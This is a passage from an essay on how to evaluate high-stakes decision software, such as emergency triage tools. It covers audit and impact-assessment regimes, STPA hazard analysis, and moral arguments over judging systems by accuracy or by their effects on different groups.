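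For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that largely replaces human discretion and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad audit. The city's own checks were also weak. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

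Canada has also published few assessments. In 2024, a register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University listed 303 automated tools in Canadian government, while federal departments had published 18 assessments. Many of the 303 predate the directive or don't make decisions about individuals, so most of the difference may be lawful. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the officials in charge call the process a work in progress. A witness who had worked on the directive told a parliamentary hearing, recorded by openparliament.ca, that departments wanted to know what standard they had to meet but nobody had developed one. In late 2024, officials proposed that a senior manager sign a report on each system's fairness and effectiveness, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the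 Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed a process with a stronger incentive to comply. In its 2022 case study with England's National Health Service, companies and researchers who wanted access to a planned national collection of medical images would write an impact assessment, discuss it with patients in a workshop and revise it. A committee would then read the assessment before deciding whether to release the data, so an applicant who wrote a careless one could lose the project. The study shows how a health service could organize this, but it has no results on whether patients fare better.

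### Paperwork or a record to check

Critics say that assessments become forms that staff fill in after the real decision. Companies have an incentive to treat them as a formality. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) observe that a company that documents a weakness gives regulators, competitors and plaintiffs something to use against it, while one that says little avoids that risk. Lawyers therefore have good reason to advise clients to write vaguely. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose independent certification based on real-world results, so that companies could benefit from good evidence.

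Selbst offers a partial reply in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). He distinguishes between making organizations think about harm early and creating documents that others can learn from later. A company that treats the assessment as a formality may fail at the first and still leave a useful record. Robodebt partly supports him, since written legal advice from 2014 helped the Royal Commission establish what officials had known, but that advice did not stop the scheme.

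Environmental law has the longest record of impact assessments to check. Ralf Buckley audited Australian impact statements in 1991 and found that few contained forecasts precise enough to test against monitoring data. He put the average accuracy of the testable forecasts at 44%. Forecasts that poor are a reason to measure a system's effects after deployment and not to treat an assessment as evidence that the system is safe.

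The usefulness of an impact assessment depends largely on whether its forecasts are worded so that they can be proved wrong. "Some patients may experience delays" is too vague to test. A testable forecast would be "The median wait for level 3 patients will rise by no more than five minutes in six months, compared with two departments that don't yet have the tool." None of the Canadian, European or American rules require forecasts to be testable. Canada comes closest to providing a usable record, because government departments must publish the whole assessment and later report on effectiveness.

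### Hazard analysis

Engineers traditionally look for harm before a system is in use by asking how each part could fail and how likely that is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that this misses many modern accidents, because reliable parts can make an unsafe system. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. According to the most likely explanation, the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as a landing, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, and the software met its written requirements, so the accident came from how the two interacted.

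Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. In an emergency department, the analysts would first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a death in the waiting room, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a critically ill patient whom nobody is watching. They would then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each person or program gets back. The third step is to take each action in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities, shown here for a nurse's decision to keep a patient under close observation:

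| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A patient with early sepsis sits unobserved |
| Somebody takes it when it causes harm | A mildly ill patient occupies the last monitored bed |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Observation starts only after the nurse has filled in every field for the tool |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The nurse ends observation when the tool lowers the rating, and the patient gets worse |

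Last, the analysts work out how each of these could happen. Suppose the tool correctly rates a patient as level 4 from vital signs taken on arrival, and the nurse follows the rating and places the patient in the queue. The department has stopped rechecking level 4 patients because the tool has been reliable, and the tool recalculates only when someone enters new vital signs. Two hours later the patient has septic shock, but the screen still shows level 4. The rating was correct for the data the tool had and the nurse followed the rules, so an accuracy test would record a success. The department could remove the danger without changing the software by requiring nurses to recheck everyone who has waited an hour.

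Leveson describes a comparison, organized by the American electricity industry's research institute, in which several teams analysed the design of a nuclear plant with different methods. She reports that the plant had already had an accident, which the organizers did not tell the teams about, and that only the STPA team found its cause. This is a single case reported by the method's inventor, but it fits her argument about what the older methods leave out.

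STPA doesn't estimate how often a hazard will occur or account for benefits, so it can't be used to determine whether a tool does more good than harm. Its results also depend on how well the analysts know the workplace. In an impact assessment, it is most useful for forecasting harm, where a questionnaire might have only a general question about health risks. The hospital would learn from the analysis of the waiting room that it should record how long level 4 patients go without a recheck, starting before it buys the tool.

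## Arguments for and against making effects the standard

An impact assessment can forecast that a triage tool will help most patients and harm a few, but whether a hospital should use the tool also depends on what the hospital ought to value.

Two imaginary triage tools show how the possible answers differ. A city's emergency departments see 100,000 patients a year, 10,000 of whom need an interpreter. Tool A rates every patient correctly, but the departments are too short of staff to act on its ratings, so nobody's care changes. Tool B makes mistakes and regularly undertriages patients who need an interpreter, but staff act on its ratings, and doctors reach many other seriously ill patients sooner.

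| | Nurses alone | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ratings, patients who need an interpreter | 70% | 100% | 60% |
| Correct ratings, everyone else | 70% | 100% | 80% |
| Deaths a year, patients who need an interpreter | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Deaths a year, everyone else | 180 | 180 | 154 |
| All deaths a year | 200 | 200 | 180 |

### The argument for effects

The case for judging software by its effects has four premises:

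1. Institutions use high-stakes software to change what happens to people.
2. The accuracy of its outputs matters mainly as evidence of how those people will fare.
3. That evidence is often weak.
4. When mistakes can cost lives or liberty, an institution should rely on the best evidence it can get of how people fare.

It follows that where the stakes are high, effects should decide whether an institution uses the software.

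The first premise is secure for triage software but less secure for software that works out what someone is entitled to. A pension office exists to pay people what they are legally owed. A correct payment is right even if the pensioner would have been just as healthy and happy without it.

The third premise has the most evidence, including the Kenyan trial and the mammography software. Accuracy can also mislead more subtly. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learned from hospital records that patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission. The records were right, but these patients did well because hospitals were more likely to put them in intensive care. A hospital that withheld intensive care because of the low score would remove the cause of the good results. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* gives a similar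 case in pneumonia, where seemingly accurate predictions of low risk lead to poor triage decisions, which then make the predictions wrong.

Evidence of effects can be weak too. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues, using automated driving as its example, that data from real use support a claim about a system only under stated conditions and assumptions. A poor before-and-after study may deserve less trust than a good accuracy test, so the fourth premise requires the best evidence rather than any study that counts deaths.

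### The strong claim and the moderate claim

"Effects should decide" can mean that only effects count, or that accuracy is not enough. Few people defend the first, stronger claim without qualification. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) comes closest. In its method, the people responsible for a programme first state how much they value each possible result. A computer then searches for the decision policy with the highest expected value that the budget allows. The method gives no separate weight to properties of the predictions, such as equal error rates.

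One example is a public defender's office in California that could pay for clients' rides to court. If the office cared only about attendance, an $80,000 budget would provide an average of $7.40 in rides per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, as Vietnamese clients live farther from the courthouse on average. But the office can tell the program that it also values equal spending. So even a standard based on effects can take into account how an institution distributes its help, as well as how many court appearances that help produces.

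The moderate claim has many more supporters. Mondal and Bhardwaj hold that benchmark performance is "necessary but not sufficient evidence of utility" for any system whose use has serious consequences. They would keep benchmarks for low-stakes comparisons and quick development. Ho and colleagues take a similar position on government AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that people often use "evals" to mean benchmarks, so a model can pass its evals even if nobody has studied what it does for its users.

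The four premises support the moderate claim, but they support the strong claim only if accuracy matters solely as evidence of the software's effects. Some of the objections below are reasons to reject that assumption.

### What moral theories imply

Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, set out the philosophical positions. Consequentialism holds that only outcomes matter morally. In its "act" form, the best action is the one with the highest expected value:

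a* = the action a that maximizes E[v(c)]

Here c stands for all the consequences of the action, and v for their value. Rule consequentialism instead holds that the right set of rules is the one that would lead to the best outcomes if people always followed them. Deontology holds that some actions are wrong, or required, whatever their results. In the formula, this means removing options before finding the maximum. Social contract theories hold that the right rules are those that free and reasonable people would agree to, for instance without knowing what position in society they would have.

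| View | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | The best option | Better than nurses alone |
| Act consequentialism | Not worth paying for | Use it, because it prevents 20 deaths a year |
| Rule consequentialism | Not worth paying for | Depends on what happens if every hospital may make such trades |
| Deontology, with a duty not to worsen one group's care | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Social contract | Permitted, but nobody would want to pay for it | Disputed |

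Rule consequentialists might reject tool B if they expect people who need an interpreter to hear about it and avoid the hospital when they are ill. Social contract theorists disagree. The economist John Harsanyi thought that people who didn't know their own position would choose the best average, and tool B lowers the average death rate from 2.0 to 1.8 per 1,000 visits. John Rawls thought they would guard against the worst position. With tool B, the death rate for the worst-off group is 2.6 per 1,000, compared with 2.0 for everyone under the nurses.

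Card and Smith use consequentialism, without claiming that it is correct, to criticize the usual fairness tests in machine learning. These tests consider only the people a system rates, the immediate result and a single statistic. Tool A would pass every such test without helping anyone.

### A right to a correct and explained decision

Suppose a court wrongly convicts someone of theft but imposes no punishment, and nobody else ever hears of it. Most people would still think the court had wronged that person. If they are right, correctness sometimes matters in itself.

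Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, found that automated systems undermined the notice and hearing that American law requires before the government takes away certain benefits. Programmers of Colorado's benefits system, for example, applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, although the law didn't allow those limits. The system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so patients couldn't find out what had gone wrong. Hearing officers also tend to trust computers, which weakens the hearing, and the Horizon prosecutions show how much damage such trust can do.

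A consequentialist can reply that explanations and hearings are valuable because they correct errors. Much of Citron's argument is consistent with this view. Courts use a cost-benefit test from the 1976 case *Mathews v. Eldridge* to decide how elaborate a hearing must be. The test weighs the person's interest and the chance of avoiding an error against the cost to the government. Citron objects that it undercounts the benefits when software makes the decision. Suppose an error in the code costs a patient $6,000 in benefits and an expert would charge $40,000 to find it. For one patient, the expert isn't worth the money. But if the error has cost 500 patients the same amount, finding it is worth $3 million, and the corrected program costs almost nothing to run in future cases.

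This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the wrongly convicted person has a complaint even if no error rate would improve. The strength of that complaint seems to depend on the decision. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked two British citizens' juries, with 36 members in all, to choose among three imaginary systems after hearing from experts for several days. The most accurate system gave no explanation, and the least accurate gave a full one.

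| Scenario | Jurors who chose the most accurate system, with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Kidney transplants | 33 of 36 |
| Stroke diagnosis | 31 of 36 |
| Recruitment | 9 of 36 |
| Criminal justice | 8 of 36 |

In the medical cases, jurors wanted accuracy for its effects, such as saving lives and avoiding wasted kidneys. That supports the second premise for medicine. In criminal justice, they cared much more about the explanation. The juries were small, and the organizers stipulated each system's accuracy. Jurors did not choose between accuracy and better outcomes, so the votes can't show whether they would prefer tool A or tool B.

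In triage, a right to a correct rating is hard to separate from a right to good care. A correct rating does little for a patient who isn't treated any sooner because of it. Patients can still reasonably expect a way to challenge a rating, even though a formal hearing is impractical during triage. A patient could ask for a recheck, and a nurse could overrule the triage tool and record why.

Giving people a proper way to challenge decisions costs money, which reduces the savings that attract buyers to the software. Wang and colleagues examined eight systems, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection, and judged that none gave people an adequate way to contest decisions. An evaluation of net effect should include the cost of adding an adequate process.

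### Gains for most people and losses for a few

Tool B prevents 26 deaths among most patients but causes six among those who need an interpreter. Adding these together gives a net gain of 20 lives, a figure that doesn't show the six deaths. Card and Smith point out that adding up everyone's welfare treats two situations as equal if their totals match, however unequally the people in them fare. Mondal and Bhardwaj call aggregation "itself a form of concealment" and want separate results for each group.

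Defenders of the effects standard can accept separate reporting and give some people's gains more weight. They can also point out that without tool B, 26 more people in the larger group would die each year, and that these deaths matter just as much even though nobody can identify the victims in advance.

Yet looking at the groups separately reveals a third option. The city could use tool B for most patients and have nurses rate those who need an interpreter. If that brought deaths in this group back down to 20 and changed nothing else, the total would be 174 instead of 180. So even somebody who cared only about the total should oppose using tool B for everyone.

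The separation might be harder to make in a shared queue. If tool B helps most patients partly by moving them ahead of patients who need an interpreter, restoring those patients' places would make the others wait longer. The city would have to find out how much of the harm comes from bad ratings, which it can correct, and how much from the order of the queue.

A high rate of undertriage in one group also doesn't prove that a tool has made that group worse off. If nurses without the tool had rated only 50% of patients with an interpreter correctly, tool B's 60% would be an improvement, even though it rates 80% of other patients correctly. The gap would still be a reason to improve the tool, but removing it would make ratings less accurate for patients with an interpreter.

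Requiring equal accuracy across groups can harm the people it is meant to protect. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show this in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* with the example of diabetes screening in the United States, using survey data on 18,000 people. They assume that screening is worth its cost and trouble for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. At that cut-off, screening misses 1.7% of White people with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian people with diabetes. Cut-offs of 0.9% for White people and 2.5% for Asian people would equalize the two rates at 0.7%. But some White people would then be screened when it isn't worthwhile for them, and some Asian people who would benefit from screening would miss it.

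Ignoring race doesn't solve the problem either, because a model without race and ethnicity underestimates the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people. It would leave out nearly 14% of Asian people even though screening would benefit them, and would screen about 9% of White people even though it wouldn't. The researchers acknowledge that doctors may have other good reasons to leave race out, such as to avoid encouraging the belief that racial differences are biological.

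Diabetes screening is an easy case because testing one person doesn't prevent another from being tested. Still, it shows that the better response to worry about a minority is to measure the effects on each group, rather than go back to accuracy as the standard.

### What developers control

The developer of tool A did everything right, and the same software might save many lives in a city with enough staff to act on the ratings. It seems unfair to call the tool a failure because of a shortage of nurses, and a developer who expected to be judged this way might sell only to rich hospitals.

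The answer to this objection is that choosing a tool and assigning responsibility for its results are separate decisions. When a hospital decides whether to use the tool, the effects in that hospital matter, whoever is responsible for them. A regulator or court may have to decide who should answer for a bad result, which should depend on what each party could have known and changed. Tool A can therefore be a poor purchase for this city even if it is not a defective product.

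The causes of the deaths under tool B could be divided like this:

| Possible cause | Who can do something about it |
|---|---|
| The training data included few interpreted conversations | The developer |
| No interpreter works at night, so nurses' notes are short | The hospital |
| The standard threshold suits departments with more beds | The developer, who chose it, and the hospital, which can change it |
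| Nobody compares results by language | The hospital, which has the records, and the developer, who could require the comparison in the contract |

Developers also control more than the objection suggests. Someone has to choose what a tool predicts and the threshold for calling a case urgent, and these are policy choices. Wang and colleagues warn that government agencies often don't notice that they are handing such choices to a company when they buy its software. A developer who chose the threshold shares responsibility with the hospital for its effects.

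The EU's AI Act already gives suppliers duties to monitor and report, and a separate article covers the duties of organizations that use high-risk systems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI with aviation and medicines, where reporting of accidents and side effects is long established.

Dividing responsibility between the developer and the hospital risks letting each blame the other. The developer may say the hospital's notes were too short, while the hospital may say it bought the tool for the notes it had. A contract can reduce this risk if it requires the developer to state the conditions under which the tool works and the hospital to share its results by group. Neither can investigate the six additional deaths alone, because the developer has the model and the hospital has the patients' records.

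### Disagreement and gaming

People who agree to judge software by its effects may still disagree about which effects matter. Card and Smith find three sources of disagreement: how valuable different outcomes are, how likely each outcome is, and how much the distant future counts. Better evidence can settle only the disagreement about likelihood. Card and Smith conclude that any measure of value is "inherently contested and political".

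*Designing Equitable Algorithms* simulates a court that has $10,000 for rides and wants more people to appear for their hearings. Black residents live farther away on average, so their rides cost more. The policy that produces the most appearances gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents and results in 730 more appearances than providing no rides. Giving them half the rides would result in 710 more. No calculation can establish whether a more equal split is worth 20 additional missed hearings, but people who disagree about it can now see the tradeoff.

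Judging software by its accuracy also involves subjective choices. Someone has to decide what goes into the answer key and how bad a missed patient is compared with a false alarm. Mondal and Bhardwaj respond to the objection that judging by effects is subjective by arguing that the choices behind a benchmark are more subjective, because nobody states them. They want evaluators to publish their goals and measures before a study begins. That doesn't make the choices correct, but it stops an evaluator from picking whichever outcome turned out well.

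Gaming is a more practical problem. Wang and colleagues discuss a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how long patients would likely live after a transplant, which aims directly at an effect. But patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, so people with kidney disease would have had less reason to look after their kidneys. This was one reason the proposal was rejected.

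Institutions can game outcomes too. If the city judged tool B by deaths in the emergency department, the department could improve its figures by moving dying patients to a ward sooner. The city could prevent this by counting all deaths within 30 days, wherever they occur, and having someone outside the department count them. In general, an outcome is harder to fake than a score if it is serious, covers everyone and comes from records the institution doesn't control.

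Good results can also fade as people adjust. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a computer's prediction of who will crash. Accidents fall at first. Then families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who pass come to believe they are safe drivers and take more risks, which cancels the gain. The example is fictional, but the effects of Kentucky's risk scores did wear off.

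### Where the burden of proof should lie

Requiring proof of benefit before a tool is used delays any good it would do. If tool B really saves 20 lives a year, a two-year wait means 40 deaths it would have prevented. Waiving the requirement means people get hurt if the tool turns out to be harmful. Mondal and Bhardwaj argue that the cost of an evaluation should be compared with the cost of the harm it prevents, but a fair comparison also has to include the benefits the evaluation delays.

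Wang and colleagues put the burden of justification on developers and the institutions that use their systems. They criticize "predictive optimization", in which machine learning predicts a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. A triage tool that predicts whether a patient will enter intensive care fits this definition, but one that imitates experienced nurses does not. After reviewing 387 articles and reports, they tested eight widely used or especially consequential systems for seven common faults, such as predicting the wrong thing or failing in a new setting, and found at least partial evidence of every fault in every system. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate" and offer 27 questions that developers should have to answer first. In the version published in 2024, they argue instead that these faults cause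 predictive optimization to fail "on its own terms".

The eight systems were not a random sample, and some of the evidence is circumstantial or comes from similar systems. This evidence justifies asking the questions, but not presuming that the next system will fail. Wang and colleagues would demand more justification when a public body makes the decision, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. Emergency triage meets at least two of these conditions, since a patient with chest pain can't go elsewhere and a mistake can be fatal.

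Existing practice is rarely held to the same standard. Defenders of prediction point out that governments often write eligibility rules without checking whether they work. Wang and colleagues agree that such checks are rare, but reply that nothing prevents governments from doing them. In California, nurse triage missed a third of critically ill patients and undertriaged Black patients more often than White patients. If the city rejected tool B for treating one group worse but never examined its nurses' triage, it would leave any existing injustice in place.

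The city still has reasons to ask more of new software than of nurses. A fault in tool B would affect every department on the same day, whereas mistakes vary from nurse to nurse. Card and Smith ask institutions to consider this effect of replacing many human decision-makers with a single policy. They also want a high standard for any policy that imposes a definite burden now for a possible gain later. These reasons justify requiring extra proof of the software, but the city should still measure its nurses. A trial would provide that proof and measure the nurses too, because they are the comparison group.

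A trial also means that the city doesn't have to choose between using the tool everywhere and waiting. Suppose the city doesn't know whether a tool would prevent 20 deaths a year or cause 20, and thinks the first has a 60% chance. The tool will be in use for ten years. The table shows the expected number of lives saved:

| Policy | 60% chance that it helps | 95% chance that it helps |
|---|---|---|
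| Never use it | 0 | 0 |
| Use it everywhere and never check | 40 | 180 |
| Test it in half the departments for a year, then keep or drop it | 110 | 180 |

If the tool has a 60% chance of helping, the trial year saves two lives on average and the next nine years save 108, because the city continues only if the tool helps. Using the tool everywhere at once saves more lives than starting with a trial only if the city is more than 95% sure of a benefit, and few triage tools have evidence that would justify that confidence. The calculation assumes that one year gives the right answer, which is optimistic when the outcome is deaths, and that the software doesn't change much during the trial. The trial's advantage shrinks if the software changes too quickly for the results to stay relevant.

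Experiments on people need their own justification. Card and Smith think medicine has one, because people largely agree on its goals, findings tend to carry over from one patient to another, and participants have established protections. They are more sceptical about experiments in social policy. By their criteria, a trial of a triage tool is easier to defend than a trial of software that decides which families a child-protection agency investigates.

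### A rule that combines the standards

The objections are reasons to limit what an institution may do to improve the total effect, but they aren't reasons to make accuracy the main standard again. An institution could apply such limits by considering only the options that meet certain conditions and choosing the one with the largest net effect.

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) look for the bail rule that best protects public safety while satisfying a formal definition of fairness. Under several common definitions, the best rule would set different risk thresholds for detaining defendants of different races. Two defendants with the same risk could then receive different decisions because of their race, which many people would also call unfair. The fairness conditions placed on a rule therefore need as much thought as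 its goal.

For a triage tool, the rule might have four conditions:

1. The tool passes an accuracy test on set cases before it affects any patient, and again after every change. Citron proposes that independent experts write such cases for government software, including unusual ones.
2. A comparison with existing practice shows that patients benefit, or at least that the tool saves work without harming them.
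3. No identifiable group fares worse than it did before, within a margin that the hospital publishes in advance.
4. Patients can ask for a recheck, and staff can overrule the tool and see what information it used.

Tool A meets every condition except the second. The city shouldn't buy it now, but might reconsider after hiring more staff. Tool B fails the third condition if the city uses it for everyone. It could pass if nurses kept rating patients who need an interpreter, or if the developer and the hospital fixed the cause of the bad ratings.

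The third condition is hard to check by counting deaths. The smaller group has about 20 deaths a year, so a rise to 26 could easily be due to chance. But wrong ratings in that group would rise from 30% to 40%, and reviewers who checked 500 records from before the change and 500 from after would very probably notice the increase. For small groups, accuracy is often the only evidence of harm that arrives in time, so the hospital needs to measure accuracy even if it cares only about effects.

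If nobody can repair tool B and the departments can't rate the two groups separately, the third condition leads to 20 more deaths a year. A strict deontologist would keep the condition anyway, while an act consequentialist would drop it. The published margin is a compromise between these positions, and the city would have to justify its size to everyone, including people who need an interpreter.
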